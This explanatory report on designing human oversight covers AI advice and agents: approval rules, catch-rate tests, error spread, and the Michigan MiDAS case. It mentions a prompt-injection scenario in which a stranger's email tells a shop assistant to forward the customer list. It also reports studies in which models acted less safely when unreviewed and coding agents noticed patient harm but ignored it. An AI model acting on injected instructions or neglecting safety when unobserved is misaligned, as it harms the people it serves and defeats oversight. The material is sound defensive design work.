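People can be asked to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's advice, to reduce anchoring, but the evidence for this remedy is mixed. Researchers call it a cognitive forcing function, a measure that interrupts quick acceptance. According to the research review in *AI Watchdog* (2026), such measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make one-off decisions. But in an experiment on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, with 373 participants, three such measures failed to reduce it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who formed their own view first did 3 points worse than those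 who saw the AI's first, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

One explanation for that result is that the software showed the AI what the clinician had written. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that the AI's three diagnoses fully matched the clinician's in 48% of sampled cases when the AI answered second, and in 3% when it answered first. A clinician learns nothing from the agreement if the AI is only repeating their opinion. Anyone using this remedy should therefore hide each side's answer from the other until both have finished.

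Judging first also means doing the whole task by hand, which removes much of the reason for buying the system. People also dislike it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the measures that best reduced over-reliance were often those users found frustrating or cumbersome. A shop could reasonably limit the method to one order in ten and every unusually large order.

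Showing sources takes less effort from readers but can lead them to accept wrong answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease on their own, then see an AI's answer with citations, judge whether the citations supported it, and answer again. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the AI right, the physician switched to the right answer in 76.9% of cases if a citation seemed to support it, and in 34% if none did. When the physician was right and the AI wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. The numbers are small, and wrong answers with convincing citations may simply have been harder to spot. But the physicians had read the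 sources closely enough to rate them, which most users don't do.

A source can be real and relevant and still not support the conclusion. The candle maker's email about the price rise is a good reason to order candles now, but not to order 40 boxes. Last month's sales figure would help the owner much more. Similarly, the review in *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out independently. So a source should be one the reader can open and compare with the output in a few seconds. The court filings show that even a source like this isn't enough if nobody opens it.

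Flagging uncertain outputs gives readers a reason to look at particular cases. In the trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted errors into the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Three models from different developers supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

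This is probably the most promising result for a busy workplace, since the reader only has to glance at a light. But the trial doesn't show which of the two cues helped, and the organisation has to pay for three more models to assess every case. A green light on a wrong answer might also make matters worse, much as the convincing citations did. Wrong answers were far more common in the trial than they would be in a system people would keep using, so a warning had more chances to help.

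A second reader can catch many of the errors the first one misses, but only if the two work independently. If each catches 80% of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 96%. If the second trusts the first, the figure stays at 80%, and it can fall lower if the first is less careful because somebody else will check. In *Leiske v. Kidd* the useful second reader was the opposing side, which had a strong incentive to find fault. An organisation can partly imitate this by asking the second reader to find the strongest objection to a recommendation, and by not revealing what the first reader decided. This roughly doubles the reading time, so it suits rare, high-stakes decisions better than routine ones.

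Finally, an organisation can check a random sample of decisions afterwards. This takes less time than giving every decision a second reader and annoys fewer people, but it finds rare errors slowly. If 1 decision in 100 is bad, a sample of 50 has a 39% chance of containing a bad one, and raising that to 95% takes a sample of about 300. Sampling also comes too late to change the decisions it examines. Its main benefit may be that readers learn how the advice turned out, feedback that Berger and colleagues found missing from most experiments. For the shop, this could be a monthly list of what the assistant recommended, what the owner ordered and what sold.

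### Telling real interpretation from nominal

These remedies are worth little unless someone measures whether readers catch errors. Signatures and training records can't show this, as the Delaware firm found out. An organisation can test its own readers in five steps.

1. Record each recommendation, the reader's decision, the time between them and whether the reader opened the evidence. In a random sample of cases, hide the recommendation until the reader has written down an answer. Otherwise there's no way to distinguish agreement from deference.

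2. Calculate the override rate, the share of recommendations that readers reject or change, and compare it with the system's error rate from audited cases. Readers can't catch more errors than they override. If the assistant gets 5% of orders wrong and the owner overrides 0.5%, the catch rate is at most 10%. A higher override rate proves much less, because the owner may be changing the wrong orders or, as with the 20 boxes, not changing them enough.

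3. Compare the time per case with the shortest time in which a competent person can do the check. If it takes 40 seconds to open the sales records and find the candles, an owner who accepts in 5 seconds either knew the figure already or didn't check. Averages hide this, so look at the fastest tenth of decisions, and at whether readers slow down for unusual cases. Long times aren't proof of attention either, since the recommendation may have sat on the screen during lunch.

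4. Give readers cases in which the system is known to be wrong, mixed with many in which it's right. Use errors that it has really made, and make sure that nobody can act on a planted one. In medicine, this means old cases with known outcomes. Tell readers that the tests exist but not when they come, and keep them rare, because people who expect errors look harder than they normally would. Where readers have written down their own answers first, calculate the two rates that Chanda and colleagues used: how often a reader who was wrong adopts correct advice, and how often a reader who was right resists wrong advice. Their physicians managed about 64% on the first and 65% on the second. Twenty planted errors give only a rough answer. If the owner catches 16 of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

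5. Compare the errors that readers catch with the good recommendations they spoil, weighted by how much each would cost. If they catch few errors, find out which of the five needs is missing and test again after supplying it. More training won't help someone who has 5 seconds per case.

If reviewers continue to catch only a small share of the system's errors, the organisation should choose limits and safeguards as if the system acted directly, even if its official procedures require human review.

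## Deciding which actions need approval

Whoever sets up a direct-acting system has to decide, for each kind of action, whether the system may go ahead by itself, must ask first or may never do it. Each decision is a *standing rule*, made once and applied to every action of that kind. If the shop's assistant has to ask about everything, the owner spends the morning approving requests and soon stops reading them. But if it never has to ask, the owner has no chance to stop a mistaken order for 40 boxes of candles before it is placed.

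IMDA describes how Dayos, a company that automates office work, decided when the agent that handles its own staff's IT requests needs approval. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between programs, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

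Sorting actions by how reversible they are seems sensible, but it is easy to misjudge whether an action can be undone. Dayos classed access requests as fully reversible. An engineer can withdraw access in seconds, but the employee will still know any salaries they read in the meantime.

### Six properties that matter

- Reversibility. It's safest to count only what the shop can undo by itself, since a supplier who took candles back last year may refuse this year.
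- Size of the loss. This means whatever is left after the owner has repaired as much as possible. For the 40 boxes, that's most of the price if the candle maker won't take any back.
- Effect on outsiders. A wrong stock figure stays inside the shop. A payment to the wrong person or an email that accepts a contract creates obligations to people who never agreed to rely on the assistant.
- Sensitivity of the data. Actions that change nothing can still do harm. When Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of tool calls from 1 to 10, retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6.
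- Number of repetitions. An agent can repeat one mistake all morning, or make it once in a call that reaches everyone on the mailing list.
- Time until someone notices. If the assistant overpays a supplier by $5 a day and the owner reads the bank statement once a month, the loss is about $150. A 14-day right of return is useless if the owner first opens the boxes on day 20.

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar list to test AI models and adds two useful factors: how vulnerable the affected person or thing is, and how much else depends on it. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The wording of the request stays the same, but the computer is running a video editor in one version and an intensive-care monitor in another.

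People should set the rules for which actions need approval, and software outside the model should apply them, rather than leaving the agent to judge for itself. Shang and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,249 items. When they changed a scenario so that nobody could review the action before it took effect, 52.3% of the cases that models had originally handled safely became unsafe, even though an agent should be more careful when nobody can catch its mistakes.

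### When asking is worth its cost

The six properties help to rank actions, but they don't show where to draw the line. For that, we can compare what asking costs with what it prevents. Six quantities are needed:

- *p*, the chance that the action is wrong
- *L*, the loss if a wrong action goes ahead
- *d*, the reviewer's catch rate
- *c*, the cost of asking, including the reviewer's time and any delay
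- *f*, the share of good actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses
- *B*, the cost of each such refusal

If the system acts without asking, the expected loss per action is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the organisation pays *c* every time. It also still suffers the mistakes that the reviewer misses, which cost *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* on average, and it loses (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* through good actions refused. Asking is therefore cheaper when

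*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

The left side is the loss that review prevents, and the right side is what review costs.

Suppose 2% of the assistant's candle orders are wrong and each wrong order costs $50. Without review, mistakes cost an average of $1 per order. Checking an order takes the owner a minute, worth $0.50, and the owner never refuses a good one, so *f* is zero. An owner who catches 60% of the mistakes saves an average of $0.60 per order, which justifies the $0.50 check, but one who catches 10% saves only $0.10. The owner has to catch at least half of the bad orders to make the approval requests worthwhile.

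Even for the careful owner, approval requests save only slightly more than they cost. If that owner also refuses 1 good order in 100, and each refusal loses $20 in sales, each request costs about $0.20 more and the shop would do better without them.

But it would be a mistake to stop there, because the 2% is an average over very different orders. Suppose that of every 100 orders, 95 are for up to 6 boxes and only 1% of these are wrong, while 21% of the 5 larger orders are wrong. To keep the sums simple, assume that a mistake costs $50 either way and that the owner catches 60% and refuses no good orders:

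| Orders | Number | Share wrong | Saved per request | Cost per request | Net effect of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 boxes | 95 | 1% | $0.30 | $0.50 | −$19 |
| More than 6 boxes | 5 | 21% | $6.30 | $0.50 | +$29 |
| All | 100 | 2% | $0.60 | $0.50 | +$10 |

Asking only about the large orders is worth nearly three times as much as asking about all of them, and the owner gets 5 requests instead of 100. So it's usually better to find a feature that separates risky actions from routine ones than to argue about whether orders as a whole need approval. IMDA also suggests asking for approval when behaviour is atypical, such as when a delivery route is twice as long as the median.

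### Horvitz's three choices

The formula is a simple version of an idea from Horvitz's 1999 paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. Horvitz proposed that a program choose between acting, asking and doing nothing by taking the option with the highest expected utility, the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The test case was LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then opened the calendar, asked the user, or did nothing.

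To see how this works, give each outcome a value between 0 and 1. These values are invented:

| | User wants a meeting | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the chance that the user wants a meeting is 50%, asking has an expected value of 0.7, while acting and doing nothing each have 0.5. The same calculation at other probabilities shows that it's best to do nothing below 25%, act above 75%, and ask in between. These thresholds depend on the circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar window is worse for someone concentrating on something else, so the program should be surer before opening one.

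LookOut's users could also set the two thresholds directly, without assigning values. The shop owner can likewise have the assistant ask about every order above 6 boxes.

The shop's formula has separate terms for the reviewer's errors, which Horvitz's model can include only in the value of asking. Unlike Horvitz's model, it leaves out the option of doing nothing, because it assumes the owner has already told the assistant to keep the shelves stocked. That assumption fails when an agent comes up with an action nobody requested. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which extends Horvitz's approach to language-model agents, rules out any external action if the agent doesn't know whether it is authorised, though the agent may still ask for authorisation. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) points out that Horvitz's model covers one decision at a time. The model therefore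 doesn't account for an early mistake that spoils the next ten steps.

### Where the numbers come from

An organisation can estimate *p* by auditing past actions and *d* by planting errors, but both estimates are rough. After 100 orders without a mistake, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, which is above the rate in the shop example. It makes sense to try the formula with the highest and lowest plausible values, because if asking for approval is worthwhile at both, more precise estimates wouldn't change the decision.

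A bigger difficulty is that *d* depends on how often the system asks. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, first worked out the best policy for 125 mostly difficult actions by coding agents, counting a missed catastrophe as 50 times as bad as a needless question. That policy was to ask about almost everything, but the calculation assumed a reviewer who never gets tired.

Turan then simulated a reviewer who tires. This reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, after which the catch rate falls by 2 percentage points per request until it reaches 20%. When the system asked for approval of every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it asked about only 64% of actions, 42% got through, even though the system let some dangerous actions pass unreviewed. Turan assumed the rate of fatigue rather than measuring it, so the exact figures mean little. But if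 people tire at all like this, a needless request takes up the reviewer's time and also makes them less likely to review the next request properly.

### Losses too large to average

By the formula, a 50% chance of losing $100 is as bad as a one-in-a-million chance of losing $50 million, since the expected loss is $50 in both cases. But most businesses could absorb a $100 loss and wouldn't survive losing $50 million.

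Suppose the assistant can pay suppliers from the shop's main account, and one payment in a million wrongly empties the account, costing $200,000 and closing the shop. The average loss is $0.20 per payment. If the owner catches 60% of such errors, reviewing each payment saves an average of $0.12. The review costs $0.50, so under the formula, the assistant should pay without asking. That average may be useful to a software company whose customers make millions of payments, but it is less useful to the owner, who will lose either nothing or the shop.

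The owner also can't know that the chance of a disaster is one in a million. Even after 10,000 payments without one, it could plausibly be 3 in 10,000, and then reviewing would save $36 per payment. The owner can't tell from the shop's records which probability is right, yet the two lead to opposite decisions. Asking for approval wouldn't solve the problem anyway, because an owner who catches 60% of errors misses the rest.

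A fixed limit works even if the owner is inattentive or can't estimate well how likely the assistant is to go wrong. If the assistant pays from a separate account and the bank blocks anything above $500 a day, an assistant that goes wrong can lose about $500 before the owner checks the account the next morning. If the owner checks once a week, it can lose $3,500. The owner should therefore consider how long a problem could go unnoticed when choosing the limit.

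Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) reason similarly in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, which proposes a standard document stating what a financial firm's agent may do and giving evidence that it stays within those bounds. An agent that fails a minimum safety requirement can't get this document, however good its average performance. On platforms where staff build their own agents, they want software to make forbidden kinds of action unavailable, since a written policy alone doesn't prevent them. Anthropic also warns that the reassuring averages in its own data can obscure the riskiest deployments, where a single error may have significant consequences.

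Limits also have to cover totals, because an assistant that may order up to 6 boxes at a time without asking can still buy 60 by ordering ten times. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) recommends nested limits, such as a cap on the number of requests inside a cap on the budget, because actions that are safe individually can be dangerous together.

A limit stops good actions as well as bad ones. If the shop pays a new supplier only twice a year, the owner loses little by forbidding the assistant to make those payments and making them personally. If the shop pays new suppliers every day, a spending cap is probably better than a ban.

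### Why the name of a tool isn't enough

Standing rules only work if the software can identify which actions they cover. An owner who wants to forbid deletion doesn't want to search hundreds of tools for the ones that delete things. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether a language model could do this sorting.

Yan collected 538 tools from 36 servers that use the Model Context Protocol. Three people independently labelled 120 of them, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes tools. They recorded what each tool could do (read, send, delete, spend and so on), how sensitive its data was, and whether it affected anything beyond the user's own environment. A Claude model then assigned the same kinds of labels from each tool's name, description and list of inputs. Yan used 20 of the 120 tools to refine the model's instructions.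 On the other 100, the model identified the main action correctly for 90% and the full set of actions for 69%. Across all 120, it identified the full set for 72.5%, compared with 43% for a simple search for words such as "delete".

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rule missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% unnecessarily. Referring uncertain cases to the user raised unnecessary interruptions to 7% and reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model had high confidence in most of its mistakes. The model also labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, and five of them got different action labels on different runs.

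This is good enough for a first draft that a person checks, but not for a safeguard. If an agent has seven tools that can delete files and the rule misses one, the agent can still delete the files. Yan agrees that the sorting isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. The tools were harder to sort than a typical selection, but the three people worked only from the descriptions and never ran the tools. A misleading description could have fooled both them and the model, and the test would have counted the model's mistake as a success.

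The consequences of an action depend on how the agent uses a tool, so even perfect labels for tools wouldn't be enough. The assistant can use the same email tool to send the owner a reminder or to send every customer the wrong price. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) therefore assigns risk levels to individual calls, including their inputs. A search that reads a few records may belong at the lowest level, while a bulk export with the same tool belongs near the top. Yan's model couldn't make this distinction because it wasn't given the inputs of a call. A rule for the shop should depend on the recipient, the amount and the number of records as well as the tool.

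Sometimes the inputs aren't enough to decide whether an action needs approval either. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) give the example of an email search tool, whose risk depends on what other tools the agent has. The developer Simon Willison calls the worst combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and a way to send information out. If the shop's assistant has all three, a stranger could email it hidden instructions to forward the customer list, and each step might look routine. One remedy is to require approval for every outgoing message once the assistant has read something from an unknown sender.

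The protocol lets the provider of a tool label it as read-only or destructive. A dishonest provider can label a tool that deletes files as read-only, so an organisation can safely use a label from an unknown provider to add an approval request, but not to remove one.

### Sorting the shop's actions

In practice, the sorting is easiest in this order:

1. List everything the agent's tools can do, including what nobody intends it to do. A tool that controls a web browser can do almost anything the owner can do online. Remove the tools the job doesn't need.
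2. Find the actions whose worst outcome the organisation couldn't bear, and forbid or cap them. Do this before estimating any probabilities.
3. Allow the actions that are cheap to get wrong and easy to undo, if someone would notice a mistake in time.
4. Apply the formula to the rest, splitting each kind of action by amount, recipient or whatever else separates the risky cases.
5. Have the software check the prohibitions first and the permissions second, and refer anything left over to a person, as Huang and Zhou recommend. An action that nobody thought of then leads to a question instead of a surprise.
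6. Sort again after any important change. Hsu and colleagues point out that a new model, a new tool or wider access can make an earlier assessment invalid.

For the shop, the result might look like this:

| Action | What decides it | Standing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read the stock list | Changes nothing and reveals little | Allow |
| Correct a stock figure | The owner can restore the old one | Allow, and keep the old version |
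| Order up to 6 boxes from a regular supplier | Few mistakes, small loss | Allow, within a weekly budget |
| Order more than 6 boxes | One in five is wrong | Ask |
| Tell a supplier when the shop is open | Cannot be unsent, but a mistake is cheap | Allow |
| Accept a supplier's new terms | Binds the shop | Ask |
| Email all customers | One mistake reaches everyone | Ask |
| Pay into a new bank account | Could empty the account | Never |

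The two emails to suppliers are the hardest to tell apart because only the text shows that one of them accepts a contract. Both use the same tool and may go to the same address, so a program that checks amounts and recipients can't distinguish them. The owner could have a model read each draft, though it will sometimes be wrong, or require approval for every email except a few fixed replies. The fixed replies are less helpful to suppliers, but they can't commit the shop to anything.

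## How errors spread and where to check for them

Standing rules deal with one action at a time, but a mistake often does most of its damage through later steps. Suppose the assistant misreads the shop's records and notes that it sells 40 boxes of candles a month instead of 4. It orders 40 boxes, takes the money from the lamp budget, and tells the candle maker to expect the same order every month. Each step makes sense if the figure is right, so an owner who reviews them one at a time may find nothing wrong.

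An error can spread in four ways, and a human reader can interrupt some of them better than others:

| How the error spreads | Example | What a reader can stop | Does it affect advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later steps build on it | A wrong sales figure leads to a wrong order and a wrong budget | Everything that follows, if they read the work at that point | Yes, if the system takes many steps to produce the advice |
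| It enters a record that others trust | The figure goes into the stock list, and the accountant uses it | The entry, before anyone relies on it | Yes, if somebody files the advice |
| Copies of the system repeat it | A thousand shops use the assistant, which misreads the same price list in all of them | The error in their own shop | Yes |
| Other agents act on it | The candle maker's agent receives the order and buys wax | The message, before it goes out | Rarely, since a person reads the advice first |

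Records are risky because they don't show how uncertain their entries are. If an AI assistant guesses a sales figure from a blurred receipt and records it, the accountant who reads it can't tell that it was a guess.

Errors repeated by copies of the assistant are the hardest for a reader to notice. Each of the thousand owners sees one plausible price and can't tell that 999 others saw the same wrong one. The company that sells the assistant can compare shops, so it is much better placed to look for this kind of error.

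### How small error rates add up

If each step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time, a 100-step task about 37%, and a 200-step task about 13%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task that a system can complete with a given chance of success, *s*:

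*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

A system that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to 693 steps. A buyer who tests two such assistants on single steps might consider them equally good, although one can handle tasks ten times as long.

Real agents don't fit the assumptions behind these figures, partly because they can correct their own errors. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps but fixes half of its errors before they matter completes 50 steps 78% of the time, and one that fixes nine in ten does so 95% of the time. But to fix an error, an agent needs some sign that it made one. If a payment fails, the bank's software returns an error message, but an agent that orders 40 boxes instead of 4 gets no such message because the order goes through normally.

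The error rate can also rise during a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and had them keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. Qwen3-32B, the largest model in this part of the test, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would still have been 86% after 15 turns.

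To find out why models became less accurate as a task went on, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up histories containing different numbers of mistakes. The more mistakes a history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, they were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the task mattered too. Models that reason before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes. One of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for the next best model.

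Repeating steps also reduces errors. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that worked out an MD5 checksum, a code used to detect changes in a file, through a chain of 196 steps that each depended on earlier ones. One wrong digit along the way can make the result wrong. The researchers made the chain reliable by having the model repeat the basic operations and compare its answers. If a step is right 99% of the time and the software takes the majority of three independent attempts, it is right about 99.97% of the time, and a chain of 50 such steps succeeds 98.5% of the time. This takes three times the computation, and it isn't clear how to repeat a step such as sending an email.

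Majority voting fails if all three attempts go wrong for the same reason. Suppose the assistant again gets 1% of its steps wrong on average, but only because it can't read one supplier's price list. One task in 100 uses that list and goes wrong at every step, while the other 99 have no errors. The chance of completing a task rises from 61% to 99%, but in the bad task the assistant gives the same wrong answer each time it repeats a step, so comparing the answers doesn't reveal the error.

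### When a second model makes the same mistake

Having a model from another company check the first is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the two can share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose outcomes were known. The errors of each pair of models were strongly correlated, at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some of this correlation would occur with any forecasters, since everyone tends to be wrong when something unlikely happens. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training.

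*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how much more similar models' errors are than chance would produce given their accuracy. More capable models made more similar mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar overlap between two kinds of automated grader, with language models repeating nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model. Some of those may not have been clear errors, because the human graders sometimes disagreed with each other.

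Suppose the assistant gets 5 orders in 100 wrong and a second model checks them. If the second model misses a random fifth of the errors, 1 bad order gets through. But if half of the errors come from a cause that affects both models, the second model misses all of those and a fifth of the rest, so 3 get through.

Shared errors affect advice just as much. A shop owner who asks two chatbots how many candles to order and gets the same answer will probably feel more confident, but the chatbots may only agree because they learned from similar text. The till records are a better check because they don't depend on the chatbots' training.

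### Agents that leave problems to one another

Groups of agents can pass errors along even when each agent does its own job well. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a small false statement in the instructions of the first agent in a group. When the agents worked in a chain, one after another adopted the false statement.

Checking agents' work before combining it seems to help. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team. When agents worked separately and unchecked, errors in the record of their work multiplied 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked their results first. This can't mean that the teams failed 17 times as often, because if a single agent failed on a tenth of its tasks, a team could fail at most ten times as often. Results also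 depended heavily on the kind of task. Teams with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. On planning tasks, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse.

Better models won't necessarily stop errors from spreading. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, a 2026 position paper, reports that groups of large models reached almost complete agreement and corrected hardly any errors, while small models stayed more independent. More capable models give more persuasive reasons, including for wrong answers.

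*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked at what agents do when they find a problem outside their own part of the work. Either one agent or a team of nine wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a project manager split the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while spending an average of no more than $1,000 per patient. On the test data, even a perfect program would have had to spend about $1,445 per patient to catch that many, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

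With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 points for two less capable Claude models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a team that does well on one task may still do badly on another.

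To explain the gap, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the agents' transcripts. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, and try to fix the problem. An agent working on one part sometimes saw the harm but ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The researchers didn't control these behaviours directly, so this doesn't prove they caused the gap, and the connection was weaker in the news task. Some of the gap may reflect a decision to save money rather than a failure to notice harm.

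The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anybody's work. Having agents review one another's parts didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so teams built on other models may behave differently.

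A shop that uses one agent for ordering, one for payments and one for email could easily run into this problem. The payment agent might detect that an invoice is ten times larger than usual and pay it anyway, because quantities are the ordering agent's job. Somebody, preferably the owner, should be responsible for comparing the final order with what the shop sells.

### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

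From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud and collect money from them. Although MiDAS followed fixed rules and a federal judge called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", it is a well-documented example of what happens when a wrong output sets off a chain of actions.

*Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how an error could spread through MiDAS. When an employer's wage reports didn't match a benefit claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer within 10 days, or 14 by post, the rules treated them as having deliberately misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant said it was a mistake. MiDAS then sent notices of the finding.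 If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, MiDAS demanded repayment with penalties and interest, and after that the agency could take tax refunds and wages.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| Original handling | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
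|---|---|---|
| The computer decided | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer opened the case and referred it to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

A higher figure, 93%, often appears in accounts of the case. It comes from an earlier, partial review, in which the agency reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

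Fraud findings were about twice as likely to be wrong when no investigator had handled the case. The investigators may not account for the whole difference, because the agency didn't assign cases at random, and those it referred to them may have been stronger to begin with. The review also left out cases in which an investigator had decided that there was no fraud, so we can't calculate the investigators' catch rate from it. In most of the reversed cases, the agency had overpaid the person, but the person hadn't intended to commit fraud.

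The split between human and automated decisions is also less clear than the table suggests. In one claimant's case, an agency witness said an examiner had made the decision. But in the file, each stage was labeled "batch", which marks an automatic change, and the stages had changed within seconds of each other at night.

Many findings were wrong even when a person was involved. One likely reason, based on the court's description, is that staff could determine fraud using the same decision rules as the computer. A person who applies the rule "no reply means fraud", even carefully, will repeat the computer's mistake.

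The agency's figures point to another shared cause. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published when the agency had reviewed about half of the cases with staff involvement, attributes 72% of the reversals to averaging wages over a quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits. Spread over 13 weeks, the wages look like $500 a week, even in the weeks when the person earned nothing. An investigator who starts from that average is using the same false evidence the computer used. In another 15%, the agency got new information by contacting the claimant, which an investigator could perhaps have done at the start.

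A consulting firm had recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions for an examiner to review. But its proposal would have required examiners to get a manager's approval when they disagreed with the computer, which would have discouraged disagreement.

Once the agency had recorded a finding, other departments treated it as settled. According to a later opinion in the same case from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the head of the collections unit had no power to stop collection. Staff in the bankruptcy unit prepared files for the state's lawyers without checking whether the fraud finding was valid. People were involved at several stages after the finding, but none of them was responsible for checking whether it was right.

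Even an appeal didn't reliably stop Michigan's unemployment agency from collecting money that people didn't owe. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits, declared its findings void and later returned the money.

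Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff warned the director that the system was finding fraud too often. More than eight years later, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, as Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

### Choosing when to check

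A *checkpoint* is a point in a multi-step task where someone checks the work so far before the agent continues. Checking after every step keeps errors from spreading but uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Checking only at the end is quick if there are no mistakes, but after an early mistake the agent may have to redo nearly everything.

Zhou and colleagues developed a method for finding the most efficient schedule of intermediate checks on an agent's work. They first watched eight people use real agents for tasks such as booking a trip. The participants usually went through the same four stages. They checked whether the result was right. If it wasn't, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the problem. They then told the agent how to correct the first wrong step, and the agent redid the work from there.

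Suppose the user knows that everything up to step *i* is right and plans to check next at step *j*. The expected time needed to finish the task correctly is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*m*) × [*D*(*m*) + *K*(*m*) + *R*(*m*) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, any of which could be the first wrong one. The other terms are:

- *C*, the time to confirm the work at step *j*
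- *P*, the chance that all the steps since *i* are right
- *F*(*m*), the chance that step *m* is the first wrong one
- *D*(*m*), the time to inspect the steps from *i* + 1 to *m*
- *K*(*m*), the time to explain the correction
- *R*(*m*), the time for the agent to redo steps *m* to *j*
- *V*(*x*), the lowest expected time from step *x* to the end of the task, once the user knows that step *x* is right

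The formula is recursive because each *V* is the smallest *T* available from that step. *V* is zero after the user confirms the last step, so a program can start there and work backwards. The program can ignore *K* because the user must correct every error no matter when they find it.

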